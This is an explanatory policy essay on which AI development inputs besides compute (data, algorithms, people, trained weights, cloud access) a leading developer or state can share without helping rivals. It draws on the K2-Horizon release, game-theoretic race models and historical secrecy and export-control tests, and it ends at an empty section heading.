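# Which AI Development Inputs Beyond Compute Can Be Shared Without Aiding Rivals

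## What goes into a frontier AI model besides computing power

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers build one from computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the first three the "AI triad" and treats people as the input that produces and operates the others.

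Much of the policy debate about AI competition concerns compute, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. A company or state that is ahead, the leader, may have good reasons to share some of the other three inputs, but it has to work out which ones it can share without speeding up a rival. A rival is a competing company or state whose progress the leader does not want to help. The basic properties of the inputs are the same whether the rival is a company or a state.

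### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the developer feeds in text as small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts each next token from the ones before it. After every batch of text, an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions improve.

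The leading AI companies disclose little about how they build their models, so an open project makes a better example. On 3 September 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2026) announced K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, and released the training data, code and methods with them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the work.

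The largest of the six models has 375 billion parameters. It was first pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, in 450,000 optimizer steps that took most of the compute. Mid-training followed, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. In post-training, the model attempted tasks in settings such as a search engine or a simulated customer conversation, a checking program scored the outcomes, and the team updated the weights to favour what succeeded. The result is a 758-gigabyte set of files. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

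### The four inputs in one project

Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers run by the thousand in data centres. The K2 Team used servers that each hold eight Nvidia H200 chips. A chip busy with one job cannot do another, and whoever holds it can cut other users off. Few companies make the best chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chip design at over 90%, and TSMC alone makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Compute is therefore easier to count and withhold than the other inputs.

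Data is the material the model learns from. For K2-Horizon, the K2 Team sorted 7.75 billion web documents by quality and topic. It also used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other AI models wrote. To make part of this text, the team had two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions with their reasoning for some 250 million mathematics problems, which produced about 1.2 trillion tokens. Sharing data can therefore mean sharing the text itself or the pipeline that generates more of it. According to the K2 Team, open releases disclose these pipelines less often than any other part of model development.

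Algorithms cover the design of the network and the rules of the training run. A widely used design, the mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many sections and activates only a few of them for each token. The K2 Team built a 36-billion-parameter model this way and extended the idea to another part of the network. The team trained it on the same data as a conventional 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Near the end of pre-training, the mixture-of-experts model trailed the conventional one by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard benchmarks, while using about a seventh as many parameters per token.

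Researchers often express an improvement like this as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method would have needed to reach the same performance, divided by the compute the new method needed. If a new method does in one month on a cluster what used to take three, the gain is three. Effective compute is the compute a developer has, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data it uses. Ten thousand chips with that new method can do as much as thirty thousand with the old one. In the K2-Horizon comparison, the gain must be somewhat below seven, because the conventional model kept a small lead and some of the calculation does not shrink with the number of active parameters. The sparse model also needs about as much memory as the conventional one, which a measure of compute does not include.

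One episode from the K2-Horizon run shows what people contribute. Near step 199,555 of the first phase of pre-training, the loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from a copy of the model saved at step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at almost the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but it later ran into new trouble and restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a return to step 200,000 fixed the problem. An automatic monitor handles routine restarts, but the team deliberately gave it no guard against repeated ones, because when a run keeps failing at one step, an engineer needs to decide how far back to go. The logs are public, but the judgement behind the choice of step 196,000 is tacit knowledge, which people pass on mostly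 by working together and which documents capture only in part.

People also produce the other inputs. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before.

A trained model is the product of all four inputs, but it can also become an input for somebody else. The K2 Team used Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B to write training text, which is a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The team also copied the depth, width and other dimensions of three Qwen3 models for three of its own. The developers of these models had already published them, so the team needed no further cooperation from them.

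### Why a leader would share anything

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the reasons most fully, at least for states. They distinguish three things that a leading state or company could share:

- the resources for developing AI
- access to finished AI systems
- the financial proceeds

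Their list of resources has four entries: compute, technical talent, data, and information about training algorithms and procedures. It matches the four inputs above.

The three categories describe the form of sharing and are a poor guide to how much it could help a rival. For example, Dennis and colleagues count downloadable models under access, alongside chat applications and paid interfaces. That classification suits a user in a hospital, but for a competing developer a downloadable model is a development resource, possibly the most valuable one on offer. Money is similarly ambiguous, since the recipient can spend it on chips and engineers.

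They describe three groups of motives. One is economic development, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, where the benefits of AI might otherwise arrive late. Their examples include an innovation lab in Nairobi that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 were launching as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. A second motive is technological self-determination. A country with its own engineers and data can build systems for its own languages and needs, and depends less on foreign suppliers.

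The last group of reasons for sharing is openly self-interested. A leading state can offer AI resources in return for diplomatic support, such as help with chip export controls that the United States cannot enforce alone. It can also make the offer conditional on safety standards. A country with a secure share of the benefits may also see less reason to join a race.

Safety belongs partly in this group, because some technology protects whoever shares it when others use it. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China, to prevent collisions. They suggest that AI for defending computer networks could work similarly. China is clearly a rival, and the United States still judged the exchange worthwhile. By contrast, most of the other cases concern recipients that are far from being able to build a frontier model.

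Companies and research institutes have other motives for openness, most visibly reputation. When MBZUAI released K2-Horizon, Hector Liu, who directs its institute's Silicon Valley lab, told The National (2026) that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". Outsiders have more reason to believe results they can reproduce. Recruitment probably matters too. Top AI researchers can earn over $1 million a year, according to Dennis and colleagues, and many of them want to publish, so an employer that forbids it may have to compensate them in other ways, though it is hard to say how large this effect is. Challengers to the leading companies, such as MBZUAI, also give up less by being open because they have less of a lead to lose.

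### How the inputs depend on one another

Building or adapting an advanced system takes all four resources, so a large amount of one may do little for a recipient that lacks the rest. Dennis and colleagues call this "resource interdependence". A country gains little from a new cluster of chips if nobody there can run it. A developer likewise gains little from a detailed account of a training method if it lacks the compute and data to apply it.

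An algorithm's success can depend on several details of a developer's set-up, as the optimizer Muon shows. Researchers published Muon in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI then used it successfully on very large models. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on scaling such optimizers more efficiently, attributes that success to a fortunate fit between Muon and several other choices. Moonshot's network design kept most of the matrices small, which limited the extra calculation Muon requires. Its way of dividing the training among chips happened to spread that calculation well. The standard training software of the time also happened to store the optimizer's data in a layout that suited Muon, but more recent versions have dropped that layout. A developer with the published algorithm but a different set-up would have had more work to do.

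That work did not stop a capable competitor. DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that it adopted Muon for models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and credits it with faster and more stable training. DeepSeek had to devise its own scheme for distributing the optimizer's data across chips, and it had the engineers and chips to do so.

The best mixture of training data can also depend on model size. The K2 Team compared three mixtures of web text, mathematics and other material. The mixture that did best in trial runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models came out worst when the team projected the results to 32 billion parameters. The projected difference was only about two points on the benchmark average, so this is only weak evidence. Still, a mixture that one developer has tuned for a large model may not suit a smaller developer, or vice versa.

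Because the inputs depend on one another, a leader can probably publish a good deal without enabling a country that has no large cluster and few engineers. Publishing is more worrying when a rival already has three of the four inputs, because the fourth may be the only one it lacks and is then most valuable to it. To judge how much an input is worth, a leader therefore needs to know what the recipient already has.

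### What the giver keeps and what it can take back

The inputs also differ in what happens after the leader shares them. The last column below gives Sastry and colleagues' ratings for excludability, which is how easily the holder of an input can keep others from using it.

| What the leader shares | What the leader has left | Can the leader undo it? | Excludability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute through the cloud | Less, for as long as the recipient uses it | Yes, by ending access | High |
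| Data | The same data | No, once a copy is out | Medium |
| Algorithms | The same algorithms | No | Low |
| People | Less of their time | Partly | Medium |
| Trained weights | The same weights | No, once a copy is out | Medium |

People who share information still have it, but they lose exclusive access to it. Copying it costs almost nothing. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model would fit on an ordinary portable drive, and all the training data released for the model family takes up 21.6 terabytes. An algorithm can take up even less space. In a series of small experiments, the K2 Team confirmed that the best learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's adjustments, is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of active parameters. This rule fits on one line and can't be taken back once others have read it.

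Published information is hard to withdraw, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". Removing a paper from the website that hosts it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Patents, contracts and criminal law help somewhat, but they work badly across borders, and a foreign state may ignore them. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Keeping a method secret from the start works better, though it can still be stolen. A leader that keeps a method secret can also decide to publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. But while the leader waits, the people the method would have helped go without it.

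Because a person can work in only one place at a time, a leader that loses an engineer to a rival loses the engineer's future work as well as exclusive access to what the engineer knows. A secondment or visiting post is easier to end than a permanent move, but when the visitor goes home, the hosts keep whatever they learned.

Cloud compute is the input a leader can most easily withdraw, because the provider can adjust or end access at any time. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility among its advantages. But a recipient that has trained a model on the borrowed chips and saved the weights elsewhere still has the model after access ends. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that has planned around such support could end up more vulnerable than before if the support stops, and that a powerful state could threaten to stop it as a way to apply pressure. A government with that worry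 may prefer inputs that the leader cannot take back.

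## When helping a rival harms the leader

Helping a rival can do damage in several ways, and a leader worried about one of them may safely share something that a leader worried about another should keep. A leader that cannot take back what it has shared therefore needs to decide beforehand which harm it wants to avoid. In most models of AI races, the rival can be a company or a state, but bargains that exchange technology for restraint mainly concern states.

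### Three kinds of harm

A leader may fear that a rival will draw closer, that the whole field will speed up, or that more actors will reach a capability that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. These often happen together, but sharing can cause any one of them without the others.

Suppose a leader has used a method for a year and then privately teaches it to one rival. The rival draws closer, but the world's best systems are no better than before. If that rival could already build the systems that worry the leader, no new actor has gained a dangerous capability either.

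Suppose the leader publishes a fix for failed training runs that saves every leading developer a tenth of its time. Their ranking stays the same and no newcomer joins them, but governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare for the next generation of systems.

Releasing an old model can do harm even when it doesn't affect the race. Developers with better models learn nothing from its weights, but if the model can help an amateur make a pathogen, its release may give thousands more people that help. As a hypothetical example, if each holder of a dangerous capability had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% a year with ten holders and about 40% with fifty.

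Experts disagree about whether the greater danger is a rapid race between the United States and China or the spread of destructive capabilities through advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, covers both.

Wider access also does less damage when defenders have a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a company that can release a new AI system to everyone at once, or to defenders first so that attackers stay one generation behind. In this model, welfare depends on the gap between defenders and attackers, not on how capable the newest system is. A capability that is dangerous to spread today may therefore be acceptable to spread once defenders have used it.

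A leader worried about a rival catching up also has to choose how to measure its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. A follower with a lag of six months may need only three to catch up if it has more compute than the leader had at that stage, or if it can use the leader's discoveries. The catch-up time is more useful for a leader that wants time to test its systems.

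### A race between two developers

An invented example shows how these harms can occur separately. A leader and a rival are looking for the same discovery, and each has a constant monthly chance of finding it. The leader's discovery rate is 3 per decade and the rival's is 1. The leader's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate, 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. The average wait until one of them succeeds is 10 years ÷ (3 + 1), or 2.5 years.

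| Discovery rates per decade | Leader is first | Average wait for the first discovery | Average wait for the rival's own discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 3, rival 1 | 75% | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Leader 6, rival 2 | 75% | 1.25 years | 5 years |
| Leader 3, rival 2 | 60% | 2 years | 5 years |

If an exchange of knowledge doubles both sides' rates of discovery, the leader's odds stay at 75% and the expected wait for the first discovery halves. If it doubles only the rival's rate, the leader's odds fall to 60% and the expected wait shortens by only six months.

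Equal help can still harm the leader. Because past effort does not affect the chance of success, the last column also gives the leader's average head start in the races it wins. Doubling both rates cuts that head start from ten years to five. This does not matter to a company that only wants to be first, but a government that planned to use the head start for safety testing loses half of that time.

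The philosopher Michael Strevens proved a more general form of the 75% result in 2017, in work on why scientists share their findings. He looked at the "race-clinching probability", the chance that a group finishes first given that both groups would eventually succeed. Sharing doesn't change this probability if it shortens every group's timetable by the same factor, as doubling both rates does, if it moves every group forward by the same amount of time, or if it raises each group's chance of ever succeeding without affecting the timing. Strevens argued that self-interested scientists have reason to agree to share everything, since everyone becomes more likely to make the discovery and nobody's race-clinching probability falls.

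The result assumes that the two groups' successes are statistically independent. It also fails when sharing speeds up one group more than the other, which is likely when a leader has more to teach than to learn. A group that did not know whether it was ahead might still sign a sharing agreement, but people who run leading AI companies tend to believe they are ahead or soon will be.

The race-clinching probability also leaves out races that only one side would ever finish. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of eventually succeeding and the rival has a 30% chance, and the leader wins three quarters of the races that both would finish. The leader then comes first about 83% of the time. If sharing raises the two chances to 100% and 90%, the race-clinching probability is still 75%, but the leader comes first only about 78% of the time, because it now faces competition in many races that it would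 have won alone.

### How a smaller lead affects safety

Losing part of a lead matters more if the leader needs that lead to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

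The model also includes "enmity", a number for how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1, a competitor's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the team behind could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70%. If the leader shares a method that halves its lead, the risk rises to 85%.

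Sharing might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust between teams. By their formula, a transfer that cuts the lead by a third makes the race safer only if it cuts enmity by more than a third. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the formula cannot settle a real case, but it sets a demanding standard for the argument that sharing builds enough trust to offset the smaller lead.

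The model's best-known result is that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. This knowledge does not include technical know-how, so the result applies more to publishing test scores than to publishing training methods. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 0.5, the formulas give a disaster risk of 75% when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and 83% when both know them all. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, since states may learn that they are far apart or that they are close. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

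In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a static race leaves out whether competitors can observe one another and coordinate over time. It also leaves out how a team behaves once it has fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human participants in a simplified race and found that falling behind was itself a cause of unsafe choices. This gives a leader some reason not to want a rival to become desperate.

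*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that a laggard with limited abilities, or one whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A transfer that leaves such a laggard some way behind may therefore do little harm, but one that closes the remaining gap could lead it to start using the technology.

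### Openness as a unilateral choice and as a rule

Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if developers publish their source code and scientific ideas promptly, more of them will be close to the frontier, because they will have the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute and data. Suppose a finished system needs another six months of work to make it safe. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and remain ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken while doing it, perhaps by a less careful developer. The same applies to a precaution that makes the system slower or less capable.

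Bostrom was less concerned about the general speed-up, because he expected modest increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of AI. But he noted that safety researchers already shared much of their work, so further openness would mostly accelerate other research, and safety could fall behind. On the other hand, he thought openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

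Bostrom assumed that a little more openness would add little to what was public, because researchers at the leading companies regularly published their latest work when he wrote. Those companies now disclose much less, so a single publication from one of them could reveal more than he had in mind and have a larger effect on how fast the field moves.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much more favourable to openness. In an illustrative model, three competing labs get through the "takeoff", the critical period of AI development, in 18 months. If they all had to keep to the same limit on the share of their resources that goes into research, it would take 69 months. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the same coordinated pace if every lab published its capability findings at once, because research could no longer put any of them ahead, but each would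 still bear the danger it added.

Bostrom had also observed that a general rule of openness might reduce research spending, since developers could no longer profit from exclusive ideas, which he counted as a possible economic cost. Gan sees this effect as the reason openness would make the world safer. The two also describe different policies. In Gan's scenario, all labs publish everything immediately, and a lab that could hide its findings would again have something to gain from racing. If only the leader publishes, the race becomes closer, which worried Bostrom, and its rivals still have reasons to hurry.

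### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two competitors whose new technologies may harm both of them. The laggard gives up work on one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares discoveries of other kinds. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

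Each side has to prefer the deal to a race. A laggard very close behind has a good chance of winning, so it will not give up that chance for some lesser technology. A leader very far ahead has little to fear from the laggard, so it has little reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

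Money often cannot replace technology in such a deal. If the leader paid the laggard to stop its research, the gap would widen every year until the laggard could no longer mount a serious challenge, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still can. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

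Here, the leader's inability to take back information protects the laggard against a broken promise, though irreversibility is usually a reason for caution. Cloud compute would be a weaker offer, because the leader could end access and leave the laggard with less than it needs to compete. The leader must also accept a rival that stays closer than it otherwise might, but in return it faces one fewer competitor for the most dangerous technology.

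According to Stafford and Trager, the bargain can work without perfect monitoring. A laggard that does secret research risks losing all future discoveries from the leader, and a leader that holds back discoveries risks restarting the race. The risk of losing those discoveries will deter some laggards even if they have a fair chance of escaping detection. Still, neither side is likely to sign if the other could hide a large national programme for years.

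*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows why detection speed matters in a related agreement, where two firms both develop AI at reduced speed. A firm that cheats moves at full speed until the other notices. If the agreed speed is half the maximum and detection takes six months, the cheater gains a lasting lead worth three months of full-speed work. Better monitoring helps most when the shared risk of disaster is between two extremes, because the firms keep to the agreement however slow detection is if the risk is high enough, and even very fast detection cannot sustain it if the risk is low enough.

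The nuclear precedent gives only limited support to such a deal for AI. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that critics say sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons also received security guarantees, so it is hard to tell how much the technology contributed to their decision.

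AI makes it even harder to separate what the leader shares from what the laggard gives up. Bostrom observed that basic AI research usually produces general techniques with a very wide range of applications. A better training method for medical models may work equally well for military ones. A bargain over AI would probably have to be limited to finished applications or narrow tools, which may be worth too little to persuade a laggard with serious ambitions.

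### When a developer gains by opening its model

Companies often release a model to everyone without bargaining for anything in return. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses game theory to analyze when this is in a developer's own interest. Each developer's position in the race is measured by its scientific progress. A developer that opens its model moves forward by δ, because outsiders fix bugs and build extensions, and because a better reputation helps it recruit. Each competitor also moves forward, by its own amount Δ. The developer's payoff is its position minus that of its best competitor, so it gains from opening its model only if δ is larger than the resulting rise in the best competitor's position.

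Suppose three developers are at positions 10, 8 and 5, again with invented numbers. If the leader opens its model, it gains 1 and the developer in second place gains 2. The lead shrinks from 2 to 1, so the leader does better to stay closed. If the developer at position 5 opens its model, it gains 1 and the leader gains perhaps 0.2, which narrows the gap between them from 5 to 4.2. This fits with challengers such as MBZUAI opening their models.

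The rule covers only one of the three harms, a rival drawing closer. Suppose the leader's release adds 1 to its own position, 0.5 to the second-place developer's and 3 to the third's, moving them from 10, 8 and 5 to 11, 8.5 and 8. The lead grows from 2 to 2.5, so under the rule the leader should open its model, even though the release may bring another developer up to a dangerous capability. Mladenovic and colleagues also define social welfare as total scientific progress, which makes a faster field a benefit. A leader that wants more time for safety work would have to subtract something from that total for the faster pace.

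The model assumes that the gains from different releases add up, but two releases that reveal the same method are worth little more than one, and a method is worth more to a developer that has the engineers and chips to use it. The model also assumes that every developer knows all the gains in advance, and Mladenovic and colleagues leave uncertainty about them to future work. They warn that the exact result is very sensitive to the size of the gains, because a release can change which competitor is the strongest. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that developers in the game choose between open and closed while still building an AI model, so the game does not directly answer whether to release a finished one.

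### What changes without a single winner

In many of these models, all that matters is who wins or how far apart the competitors are. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticizes the race metaphor for implying a finish line. It argues that being ahead in AI benefits the United States only at the margin, and that this does not justify treating every policy decision as a sprint in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

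In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, the belief that one side will win everything makes a lead most valuable, but it is also the strongest reason to seek an agreement with the rival.

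Companies usually compete for customers, and several can make money at once. *Racing to Ruin* treats profits as shares of a prize, which rise with a firm's own technology and fall with its competitors'. Under this assumption, helping a rival reduces a firm's income but doesn't eliminate it. The philosopher Remco Heesen similarly found that scientists who work through a project in stages have reason to publish each result as they go, provided that early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones. AI companies fit this condition badly if most of the profit comes from the final steps, when a product is ready to sell.

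In a divided market, sharing can help a firm against its competitor. *Share to Scare* (2026) models two firms that each decide how much to produce. A firm that reveals an efficient technology lets its rival imitate it, but also shows that it is stronger than the rival had thought, which can persuade the rival to produce less. At most one firm shares, and its incentive is strongest when its technology is of intermediate efficiency. The effect depends on the rival having underestimated the firm, so a company whose abilities are well known would gain little from it.

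The harm to the leader also depends on how easily its customers can leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer whose openness makes its model cheaper for a business customer to adapt, but can also make competing models easier to use. As the customer gains experience with the model, it has more reason to stay. If that experience is equally useful with a competitor's model, the customer is harder to keep. An AI company can therefore be more open with less risk of losing customers when their experience is specific to its own model.

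States can have reason to withhold technology even when they are not in a race. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources between production and arms, where neither country's output is fully secure. The leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology even if the transfer would make the two countries richer in total. Whether each country wants the transfer depends partly on how far apart they start and how secure their output is.

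## Tests to apply before sharing an input

Governments had to decide which technical knowledge to release long before AI companies did. American officials and scientists faced the problem with atomic research in the 1940s and with Soviet visitors in the 1980s, and they left a written record of their criteria. Their rivals were states, but a company can ask much the same about a competitor. A leader considering whether to share an AI input could take the questions in this order:

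1. Does the rival already have the input?
2. If not, how soon would it get it anyway?
3. Does it have the compute, data and people to use it?
4. How much would it gain?
5. Can the leader keep the input from passing on to others?
6. Can the leader stop sharing later?
7. What does the leader gain in return?

The order of the questions is inferred from how their answers depend on one another. For example, if the rival already has a method, the leader doesn't need to work out what it is worth. Most of the questions come from published work on secrecy, export control and the misuse of research, but those about onward transfer and stopping are inferred from narrower provisions in export rules and exchange agreements.

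Two leaders could answer all seven questions alike and still decide differently, because they start from different defaults. The panel behind the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) opposed any restriction on university research unless the technology met four criteria at once:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application
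- it had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage
- the United States was the only source, or the other friendly sources had equally secure controls

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had the opposite default and kept everything secret until somebody made a case for releasing it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how a 1946 law then allowed release only if publication would not harm "the common defense and security". The second Director of Classification at the Atomic Energy Commission found it hard to conclude this about any information, since almost any technical fact helps an adversary a little. Taken literally, this standard would rule out nearly all sharing. In practice, reviewers worked from guides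 that listed which topics were safe, and in 1947 they recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 documents they examined. An AI leader also needs to judge how much a disclosure would help rivals, because nearly every disclosure will help them to some degree.

### Does the rival have it, and if not, when will it?

American export law has an unusually exact test for whether a rival already has access to something. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a controlled item has "foreign availability" when the other country can in fact obtain it from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in large enough quantity to make the control ineffective. Comparable quality includes the item's function, technological approach, performance and service life. The eCFR lists evidence that companies can use to support a claim, including foreign manufacturers'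 catalogues, trade publication articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions. Even if an item has foreign availability, the President can keep the control for national security reasons, but must try to negotiate an end to the foreign supply.

The quality of shared information matters far more than the quantity, because a rival needs only one copy. A rival that has read a paper about a training method may still lack working code, suitable settings and engineers who have used the method, so a leader should consider separately whether sharing each part of an input would aid rivals.

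The US government applied a version of this test to AI in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that trained weights needed protection because rivals could often find a model's basic design and supporting code in public sources, or reverse-engineer them, more easily than they could train new weights. As issued, the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that this threshold would rise as developers published larger models. But because the comparison used only training compute, a closed model built with much better methods could outperform every public model and still fall below the threshold.

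If the rival doesn't have the input, the leader has to estimate how long that will last. Scientists on the Manhattan Project made such an estimate in 1945, when Henry Smyth wrote the first public account of their work. According to Quist, each piece of information had to pass three tests. It had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. Competent scientists had to know it already, or be able to guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded. It also had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

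The allowance for guessing is there because rivals can learn from the mere fact that something worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI, where other companies see one company's breakthrough, conclude that it is possible, and put more effort into reproducing it. A leader that has already launched a product may therefore have less left to protect than it thinks.

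A leader can also test its guesses. In 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information. They needed three person-years, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. An AI company could similarly ask a few engineers to reproduce a method they have not seen, using public sources. Their general knowledge of the company's work would probably make them faster than a rival's engineers, so their time would be closer to the minimum a rival would need than to the average.

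*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a framework for judging whether AI publications help attackers more than defenders, advises researchers not to justify publishing something on the grounds that another group soon will. It suggests they ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make. This advice makes most sense when several labs hold the same method, because each could otherwise use the others' expected publication to justify its own. But a leader estimating how one disclosure would affect one rival still needs to know when the rival is likely to get the information anyway. In that estimate, the leader can reasonably give full weight to the rival's own research and be more sceptical of predictions about what other labs will publish.

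### Can the rival use it, and how much would it gain?

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing research most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who have the "absorption and application capacity" to understand and use it but could not have discovered it themselves. They had malicious users in mind, but the same reasoning applies to competitors.

A leader that considers only its closest competitor can miss most of the effect of sharing an input. Suppose a leader publishes a training method and three rivals read it. The strongest would have found the method in two months, so it gains two months. The second has enough chips and engineers to use the method but would have needed 18 months to discover it, so it gains 18 months. The third has no large cluster, so it gains nothing for now.

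The zone also differs between parts of the same release. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a strong scientific insight to matter most to capable groups that would have fallen just short of reaching it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable groups, because the best groups can write their own from the paper. Weights help groups that cannot afford the training.

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) estimated how much time other nations might save by using information that the United States would have to disclose during negotiations on controlling atomic weapons. Disclosure might shorten the work by as much as a year for a nation that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build such weapons within five years. The estimate did not apply to a country without those resources. It is a useful model for AI because it measures help by the time it saves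 a particular kind of recipient.

The natural measure of how much an AI method would help a rival is its compute-equivalent gain. The leader should estimate this gain at the rival's scale of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that some advances bring little benefit or even hurt performance at low levels of compute.

A rival can gain from a shared input without getting closer to the leader. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether developers with about a tenth of the leading companies' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. It said this would require efficiency gains that help the compute-poor much more than the compute-rich. If an improvement helps both groups by the same factor, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

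Epoch AI doubts that new methods meet this condition, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and some methods work better at large scale. Copying also does little to make up for a shortage of compute, since developers with more compute copy from those with less too. Training on the outputs of stronger models comes closest to meeting the condition, but it probably doesn't help enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited.

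The condition works well for a technique that becomes available to everyone at the same time. It can mislead a leader deciding whether to disclose a method it already uses, because the leader already has its gain and only the rival would gain from disclosure. Disclosure then narrows the gap by the full factor the rival gains. In the table below, the leader has ten times the rival's compute, and the method triples the leader's effective compute.

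| Situation | Leader's advantage before | Leader's advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the method together, and the rival also gains threefold | 10 times | 10 times |
| Both adopt it together, but the rival gains only 1.5-fold | 10 times | 20 times |
| The leader already uses it, and the rival gains threefold | 30 times | 10 times |
| The leader already uses it, but the rival gains only 1.5-fold | 30 times | 20 times |

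A leader that publishes a method the day it discovers it also loses by sharing. Its advantage stays at ten, but would have reached thirty if it had kept the method to itself. The loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without sharing, so comparing the leader's advantage with the day before misses it.

The leader can still use Epoch AI's condition to work out how much it can lose this way. Even if the leader disclosed all its methods, a rival with no better methods of its own would remain ten times behind because it has less compute.

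### Onward transfer, stopping and what comes back

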